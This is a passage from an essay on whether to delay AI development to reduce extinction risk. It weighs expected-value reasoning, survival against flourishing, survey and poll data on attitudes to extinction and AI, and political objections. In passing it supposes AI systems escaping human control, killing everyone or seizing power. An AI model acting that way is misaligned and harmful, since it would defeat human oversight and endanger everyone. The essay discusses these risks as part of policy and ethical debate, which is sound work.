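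The other dangers may include somebody else's AI. If a careful company waits while careless rivals carry on, the risk from those rivals counts as part of b, and it could easily be large enough to favour an immediate launch. But this holds only if the careful company's AI would stop the rivals. A delay that binds every company removes the risk from rivals, so this argument for launching immediately doesn't apply to it.

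### Tiny chances of vast value

Even someone who doubts that AI will make us safe may be unable to ignore the possibility. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humanity will last a billion years. That chance adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future, twice the 500 years we could expect after surviving this century if the risk of extinction stayed at 20% per century. If we choose by expected value, then, our decision can depend mainly on a very unlikely scenario.

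The St Petersburg game helps to show why many people distrust this reasoning. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds £1 to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, but hardly anyone would give up their life savings to play.

One way to keep tiny chances of enormous value from dominating the decision is to hold that value has an upper limit. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people live in peace on an unspoilt Earth, free to do almost anything that doesn't hurt others. Few people would give up a guarantee of this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something better, however much better it was. If such a utopia is already close to the limit, no possible future is good enough to make up for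 being so unlikely.

But an upper limit on value has odd results. If there is already a lot of happiness elsewhere in the universe, an extra happy life here adds less value, so the importance of our survival would depend on how well off aliens are. Forethought also argues that there can't plausibly be a matching limit on how bad things can get, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach. If goodness is limited to about one solar system's worth of utopia but badness has no limit, even a one in 10^22 chance that the future fills them with torment makes human survival bad in expectation. Someone who adopts an upper limit to avoid basing decisions on one tiny probability may therefore end up favoring extinction because of another.

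We could also ignore very small probabilities, though it is hard to say why one in a million should count if one in two million doesn't. The decision about AI may not depend on how we treat such probabilities. The median researcher's estimate of 10% isn't tiny, and a delay agreed between governments might reduce the risk by several percentage points. If we assume that humanity will otherwise last only another 10,000 years, each percentage point removed adds 100 years in expectation. That is enough to justify waiting a decade, even if humans never settle other galaxies. Tiny probabilities matter much more to a single donor or researcher, who can hardly expect to change the risk by a percentage point.

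### Effects that nobody can foresee

The calculations so far assume we know roughly what a delay would do. We may have some idea of its effects over a few years, but we have almost none over centuries. Even moving a meeting by an hour can affect who meets whom, which children they have, and eventually who leads a country in 2300.

Effects of this kind needn't bother us if they are as likely to be good as bad, since they cancel out in expectation. Cases where we have definite reasons on both sides and no idea how to weigh them are harder. A ten-year pause might give researchers time to solve alignment, or it might drive the work into secret military laboratories. Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that the pause lowers extinction risk by two percentage points, and a 40% chance that it raises it by three. The expected change in risk is then zero. If the future would last a billion years,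 becoming one percentage point more confident in the good result means the pause reduces the risk by 0.05 points, an expected gain of 500,000 years, while becoming one point less confident means an equal expected loss.

Nobody can tell a 59% chance from a 61% chance in a matter like this. Someone who multiplies such estimates by the value of the long-term future anyway will feel sure that the stakes are enormous but have no good reason to choose a side. In such a case, the long-term future favours neither delay nor speed, and it seems sensible to decide on other grounds, such as the interests of people now alive.

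We know more about some outcomes than others. We can be fairly confident that nobody will undo extinction, whereas governments can end a pause that turns out badly. This gives us some reason to prefer a delay that we can review every year. It is a much weaker argument for a permanent ban, or for a delay enforced by a regime that would be hard to remove.

Other sceptics think that only extinction has permanent effects, since empires and ideologies have always faded. Forethought points out that this view would support maximising the chance that *some* civilisation descended from ours survives, rather than maxipok, and that an AI civilisation might qualify. Work on alignment would then matter much less, as Barnett's argument also suggests.

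Forethought rejects this scepticism because AI could stop effects from fading over time. A dictator who could at first hold power for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and during those twenty years might get AI that could keep the regime in place forever. Distance could also make outcomes last. If a group that settles a star system can defend it against a much stronger attacker many light years away, the initial division of space might be permanent. Forethought thinks a permanent outcome of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. This is only a judgement, but if it is even roughly right, we should care about more than whether humanity survives.

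### Survival or a better future?

Maxipok treats a mediocre future and a wonderful one as equally OK. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, thinks this leaves out most of what is at stake. He distinguishes *Surviving*, which means avoiding catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment in the near term, from *Flourishing*, which means making the future better if we do survive. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) treats the expected value of the future as roughly the product of the two:

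S × F.

Here S is the probability of surviving this century, and F is the value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve.

In an example close to his own view, MacAskill assumes an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future that, if it does, is 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Eliminating the risk to survival would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future as good as possible without changing the risk would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of the future if humanity survives from 10% to 12.5% of the best feasible would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

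| Chance of survival | Value if we survive | How many times more there is to gain from Flourishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

He adds that a world that barely escapes extinction is likely to be badly run in other ways, so the futures we save may be worse than average.

A future without catastrophe could still be only 10% as good as it could be. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most plausible moral views set a high bar for a near-perfect future, so few of the futures we could reach would qualify. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, often without seeing much wrong with them. Our descendants could easily make a mistake as bad, such as mistreating digital minds. But people could still reach one of the few near-perfect futures by aiming for it.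 Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

The figure of 36 depends on how much better the best possible future is than common-sense utopia. If common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can get, we might expect F to be 70% instead of 10%. With an 80% chance of survival, there is then only about 1.7 times as much to gain from Flourishing as from Surviving.

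The comparison is also between solving two problems completely, which nobody can do, but we can compare small improvements instead. With MacAskill's numbers, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 points to the total, and one more point of flourishing adds 0.8. Working on survival is therefore still better if a point of flourishing is more than eight times as hard to gain. MacAskill regards this possible difficulty as the strongest objection to his view, since it isn't clear how anyone can improve the far future except by preventing extinction. He claims only that the two kinds of work have similar priority.

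### When safety makes the future worse

Survival and flourishing can conflict. In one of Forethought's examples, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone with engineered viruses, and a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But it would make every later century 5% worse, by permanently giving the authorities more power and leaving less room for different cultures. With the government, the future is worth 95% of what it could have been, compared with 99% without it, but maxipok still implies choosing the government.

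In his defence, Bostrom says the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. He suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best one. If so, a 5% loss of this kind would gradually disappear. Forethought replies that a dictator who lived forever might discover what was truly valuable and not care, or might take steps to avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide up space, and if only some of them used their share well, the outcome would fall between very good and very bad.

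A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that Bostrom never claimed maxipok was more than that. This describes Bostrom's position fairly, but a rule of thumb can still lead to bad decisions, and maxipok does so precisely when someone offers us safety in exchange for freedom.

The same problem arises with a delay to AI, where how we delay matters at least as much as how long. Suppose that, with MacAskill's figures, a ten-year delay would raise the chance of survival from 80% to 85%. If the only way to enforce it is a surveillance state that permanently lowers the value of the future from 10% to 9%, the total falls from 8% to 7.65%, so it would be better not to delay. If people instead use the ten years to agree on how to share power and how to treat digital minds, and this raises the value to 11%, the total rises to 9.35%.

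### Futures worse than extinction

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises a model in which the value of the future can't fall below zero. People might spread suffering wild animals across the universe, deny digital minds any moral consideration, or punish wrongdoers far too harshly. Such a future could be much worse than an empty one. MacAskill accepts that preventing astronomical suffering might be the top priority, depending on our values and how much we can do about it, though his essays mostly concern making good futures better.

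Even a modest chance of a terrible future can reverse the case for preventing extinction. Suppose survival has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 10 and a 10% chance of leading to one worth −100. The average is 9 − 10 = −1, so preventing extinction makes things slightly worse in expectation. But if we reduce the chance of the terrible future from 10% to 9%, the average becomes 9.1 − 9 = 0.1, and preventing extinction makes things slightly better. This supports the reply to Pettigrew that pessimists can work to prevent miserable futures instead of hastening extinction.

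For AI, this means alignment alone isn't enough. An AI with arbitrary goals might kill everyone, while one that obeyed a sadist could keep people alive to be tortured. If researchers used a delay only to make AI more obedient, they would reduce the first danger but might increase the second. Someone whose main fear is endless suffering should therefore favour delay if it is likely to spread power more widely or win protection for digital minds. But they have a reason to want a more humane regime to hurry if delay would let a cruel rival catch up.

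### Putting off the decisions that would last

People who want to delay AI largely want time to think before anything becomes permanent. They may be able to get some of that time without stopping AI development. Forethought suggests a temporary ban on claiming resources beyond Earth, and suggests that important treaties on digital minds and space should expire unless governments renew them. People could then have the benefits of AI sooner while leaving the largest decisions to people who come later.

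MacAskill argues that we should first aim for *viatopia*, a society with very little existential risk, many moral views, and the ability to become something better. Most people could support this without agreeing about population ethics or the value of AI successors.

These measures would help only after a safe launch. If the first superintelligence killed everyone or seized power, no treaty would be in force to expire. Launching the AI is itself a decision that may be irreversible, and we can postpone that decision only by delaying the AI.

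## Public opinion, public decisions and the political objections

If anyone delays AI for long, it will probably be governments, which answer to the public, so public views about extinction matter. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99% of people, but he expected most people to disagree, and psychologists have since tested whether they do.

### Testing Parfit's comparison

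Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. (They replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible.) Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. They counted anyone who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

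Other participants saw a changed version. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became sterile. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover from a partial catastrophe and have a long future. In a fourth, they read that, unless humanity died out, people would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

| Version | 1,251 British adults | 855 American adults | 196 Oxford students |
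|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages show how many of those who gave the expected ranking found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit was right that most people would disagree with him, but most agree when told that the future would be wonderful. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long term. In the sterility version, where nobody died, the share doubled in Britain, which supports this conclusion. In America the rise was small enough to be due to chance.

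Some of the rise from 23% to 77% may instead reflect what people believed about recovery, or how strongly the description influenced them. The original version doesn't say whether the survivors recover. If the population never recovered, even someone who cared only about the number of future lives could choose the first difference, for the reason Alexandrie gives about Parfit's 99% war. The wonderful-future version says that humanity returns to its original size and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which the original also leaves out.

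Even so, the result is awkward for equivalence views, on which the greater difference is the one with more deaths, however good the later future would be. About three-quarters of the British participants disagreed when the future was good enough.

Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 86% found extinction uniquely bad in the original version. People who hold this view are more likely to take up the cause, so their agreement is little evidence that the view is correct. But it shows that people devoted to preventing extinction tend to accept a premise that only about one in five members of the public accepts without prompting.

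Participants who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The researchers suggest that careful thought might lead people towards Parfit's view, though Narveson and Finneron-Burns have thought carefully about extinction and don't share it.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. When the researchers asked whether adding a happy person makes the world better, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. So the public seems to be either neutral about adding happy people or divided about it, much as philosophers are. People who expected a better future were more likely to think extinction very bad. The belief that adding happy people improves the world was much less strongly linked to that view.

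### Bad, but sixth on the list

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample whether extinction within a century would be bad, though they did not repeat Parfit's comparison. Between 66% and 70% of each sample said yes, and 6% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the people dying. The first reason is closer to Knutzen's unfinished business than to Sidgwick's sum of happiness.

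When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another group ranked it against seven other issues and placed it sixth, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but above transport and car crashes.

Participants thought extinction was possible this century but still gave preventing it a low priority. The median American put the chance at 5%, and the median Chinese participant at 15%. They said the chance would have to be 30% and 40% respectively before preventing extinction became the top priority. Someone who counted 500 trillion future lives would make it the top priority at a far lower probability.

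Coleman and colleagues tried to change people's minds in two ways. First, they asked some participants to imagine a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million, and to say how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the probability they then required for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't affect how they chose between spending on extinction risk and spending on things like hospitals and schools. Second, they gave other participants a short course in expected value. It didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

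People's priorities may be fairly fixed, or people may think governments know how to improve hospitals but not how to prevent extinction. Over 90% of one sample thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, but the researchers didn't ask by how much.

Surveying philosophers isn't straightforward either. Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* invited philosophers to take a survey of about fifty questions written by Torres. The post gives no results, but commenters identified problems with the questions. One item states that a world without humanity "would, all things considered, be good". A commenter pointed out that this could mean better than nothing at all, or better than a world with people in it. Someone who imagines an Earth full of contented animals might agree with the first and reject the second. Another commenter complained that many questions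 required predictions nobody is qualified to make.

### What Americans say about AI and extinction

Poll results on AI also depend heavily on wording. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of American registered voters polled around the start of June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a mid-September Politico poll, 17% of American adults said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Another 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Together, these three groups make up the majority in the headline of The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

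At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33% saw a *high* risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

These figures range from 17% to 73%, but they needn't conflict. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone could say both that she is very concerned and that extinction is unlikely. So none of these percentages is the public's estimate of the risk.

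It is also unclear what respondents have in mind. In an October 2025 poll reported by Android Central (2025), 61% of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Some people who fear for humanity may be thinking of what other people will do with AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% more about AI agents acting on their own.

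In the United States, concern that AI will end the human race has grown mainly among liberals. In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about this. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned has since risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

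Many Americans want AI companies to slow down. Politico's pollsters found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% against. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would rather slow development than stop it. But it is easier to favour a pause when nobody mentions its drawbacks. A pollster would learn much more about how bad people think extinction is by asking how many years they would wait for a cancer treatment in order to halve a 10% risk of extinction.

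On Bostrom's person-affecting model, old people have more reason to hurry than young people. An Associated Press poll gives a hint of this. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 wanted AI slowed, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. In Russia, old people seem to be more worried than young people. *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (Komsomolskaya Pravda, 2026) reports that 68% of people over 60 thought fears of AI escaping human control were justified, compared with 49% of those under 30. The Russian question was about danger, not speed, so the two results are compatible, but neither suggests that old people are eager to take risks for a longer life.

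None of these questions is about whether happy, conscious AIs would be acceptable replacements for humanity. The closest is from the Associated Press poll, in which 80% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to keep AI under human control. These respondents would presumably oppose a takeover, though some might accept successors that humanity had freely chosen.

### Successionists in the industry

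People who work on AI may be more willing to see humanity replaced. Andrew Critch estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would embrace extinction because AI will be fitter, and that 10% accept it on moral grounds. These are one researcher's estimates, not survey results, so they have no sample or margin of error.

AI Frontiers reports that Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted in favour of letting AI succeed humanity and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked there because of his posts about "AI philosophy". Others with similar opinions have a reason to keep quiet, so a survey that didn't guarantee anonymity might undercount them, though their silence isn't evidence that there are many of them.

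### What opinion can show about a moral premise

Philosophers often support their theories by appealing to what most of us believe, and experiments can check whether most of us do. They can also show which features of a case affect our judgements. If people's verdict on extinction changes when they learn that the future would be wonderful, they probably care about more than the deaths. But a majority can't make a moral claim true, so even if 77% of people think extinction is uniquely bad, the other 23% may be right.

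Public opinion matters in a different way when governments decide whether to permit a risk that everyone would bear. People have a claim to be heard even if they have misjudged the value of the future, just as patients may refuse an operation for bad reasons.

### The premise in public statements

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a short statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (quoted in Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*).

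Almost anyone could sign this statement. Equivalence theorists, and pro-extinctionists who oppose killing, would agree that the deaths of eight billion people would be terrible. Someone who agrees with Parfit might find the statement too weak, because it puts extinction beside disasters that humanity would probably survive. It could attract so many signatures partly because it left open *why* extinction would be bad, but this also means it can't be used to decide how long to delay AI or what to give up.

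Experts who argue about AI in public also tend to leave this open. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to pick out the premises in interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and what would cause what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks people can manage the dangers, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently.

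This makes the moral premise look uncontroversial, but two people can call extinction unacceptable and still disagree about whether a 1% risk of it is worth taking to cure cancer. Their disagreement about values may never come up while they argue about the size of the risk. Koçak and colleagues found that speakers left 42.5% of their premises about values unstated, a larger share than for any other kind of premise. Guests on a single podcast also may not be typical of experts.

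By September 2026 the debate had turned to policy. After current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of a slowdown. The Blaze reports that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed it was time to pace development. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. President Trump rejected the ban because he wants America to stay ahead of China. Several companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews.

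These proposals don't all require the same premise. Someone who cares only about people now alive can support reviews, and can also support a slowdown of a year or two if safety research is progressing quickly. Defenders of a ban with no end date have to think that the danger is extreme and will hardly fall, or that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the people it killed. Trump's objection concerns whether a delay would bind America's rivals, not the value of survival, and someone who thought extinction infinitely bad could share it.

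### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI already spreads misinformation, repeats social prejudices and helps people make pornographic fakes of real women. Many critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from these harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that said "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and a Washington Post article that called the danger purely hypothetical. Some critics add that the talk suits technology companies because it shifts attention from the products they sell to machines that don't exist yet.

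Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this objection in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely those harms were and how much they would matter, and in the third they rated all three.

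The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

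This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about two things at once. The ABC News poll fits with it, since 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, compared with 33% who saw a high risk of extinction. But the critics are often more concerned with legislators and funders than with newspaper readers. A parliamentary committee can hold a limited number of sittings, and a grant for studying rogue superintelligence can't also pay for a study of biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines, which is little evidence of how institutions spend time and money.

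Even if extinction talk did take resources away from present harms, the critics would need to show that this was a mistake. Which problem should come first depends on how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, and whether the money would do any good. Some measures also help with both. For example, an independent inspector with the power to halt releases can stop a model that defames people as well as one that might escape.

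### Could the stakes excuse coercion?

Suppose a government could reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million by imprisoning 100,000 innocent people for life. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the policy saves 8,000 lives in expectation and is plainly monstrous. Including Sagan's 500 trillion future lives raises the expected number saved to about 500 million, and by a simple calculation the government should then adopt the policy.

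Most people would say the calculation goes wrong in assuming that we may do anything to innocent people if the total is large enough. We can think extinction enormously bad and still think some ways of preventing it are wrong, as Riedener does when he says that we may not kill, lie or steal to reduce the risk. Governments are also bad at estimating one-in-a-million effects, especially when the estimate would give them more power. And a state that could imprison people so easily might become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe.

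These replies don't fully remove the danger. A utilitarian who is sure of the numbers can override the first, and officials who believe they are saving trillions of lives may apply the others carelessly. The objection is a reason to prefer arguments for caution that don't depend on such enormous numbers. The deaths of eight billion people are enough to justify strict laws, and an argument based only on those deaths makes it harder to justify atrocities for a tiny reduction in risk.

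However, coercion can be benign, as with speed limits and building regulations. A law that a parliament has passed, courts can review and voters can repeal is very different from a secret programme to save the future. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

People who oppose utilitarianism can also be tempted to use coercion. AI Frontiers suggests that the US government might one day block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies. If it did so because of their beliefs rather than their actions, it would be using the threat of extinction to justify punishing people for their moral philosophy.

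### Whose future?

"Humanity" can mean anything from *Homo sapiens* to any intelligent life that comes from Earth. Torres, whom Finneron-Burns quotes, says it can be defined in "many different, equally legitimate ways". The political worry is that people may support saving humanity without noticing which meaning the speaker intends. On Torres's account of longtermism, which AI Frontiers also quotes, fulfilling our potential might involve replacing humanity with a "posthuman" species and creating vast numbers of simulated people. Someone who gave money to protect humanity might not realize that this goal could exclude her grandchildren.

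The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres make a broader charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), a paper cited in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. They use "TESCREAL" for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They connect these movements' hopes for a utopia created by AI with eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children.

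This history doesn't refute the argument from lost lives, since an idea with ugly origins can still be true. But it does give us a reason to be suspicious when people are confident about which minds would be an improvement. Shiller wants to build successors without our vices, and Lavazza and Vilaça would leave out antisocial tendencies. Eugenicists were also sure they knew which traits should be eliminated. Neither proposal involves sterilising anybody by force, which is an important difference, but somebody would still have to choose the traits.

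The objection is weak against the ordinary fear of extinction. A bus driver who doesn't want AI to kill her family isn't hiding a plan for posthumans. Writers who use "extinction" in a wider sense can answer the objection by saying so.

A related complaint is that rich people in rich countries decide which dangers count. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says that existential risk shouldn't be dismissed entirely, but questions whether it is the most important risk. It quotes the charge that wealthy parties in the global North try to minimise "future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". Its example is Kenya, where people were fighting misinformation wars even before today's language models.

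Extinction would kill Kenyans too, so preventing it wouldn't benefit only the rich. Nor is the fear of it only Western, since Coleman's Chinese participants judged extinction to be about as bad as Americans did. But this doesn't fully answer the complaint, which is also about who sets the agenda. A Kenyan might agree that extinction would be the worst possible outcome and still want her government to deal first with the lies that are getting people killed this year. She may also face the same risk as a Californian from a company she has no shares in and no vote over.

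### A few people deciding for everyone

Hardly anyone has given consent, whatever the right view of consent is. A few companies decide how quickly to build more capable systems, and in the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the Associated Press poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed new rules, but Pointer reports that none is likely to advance soon.

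Companies can reply that they sometimes hold back when no law requires it. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI called off the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. This was surely better than releasing it, but the decision was the company's alone, and a public that depends on a company's judgement has no protection when that judgement fails.

The same objection applies to people who want to delay AI. Most people devoted to reducing existential risk find extinction uniquely bad, a view that most of the public does not hold without prompting. If a small group of longtermists persuaded a president to halt AI for fifty years, they would be deciding for everyone too, including sick people whom AI might have saved. They could better claim public support for a shorter delay, because many people who have never thought about the far future also want AI to slow down.

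Politicians may doubt how much voters care. Only 6% of the voters in the June poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, and Jain suggests that the danger will stay theoretical for most people until they see its effects in their own lives. With most new technologies, people can reasonably wait for the first accidents and then demand better rules, but that would not work if the first serious accident killed everyone.

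A well-informed vote in America would also leave most people without a say, since only about one person in 25 lives there. An international agreement would represent far more people, though many governments don't represent their own citizens very well.
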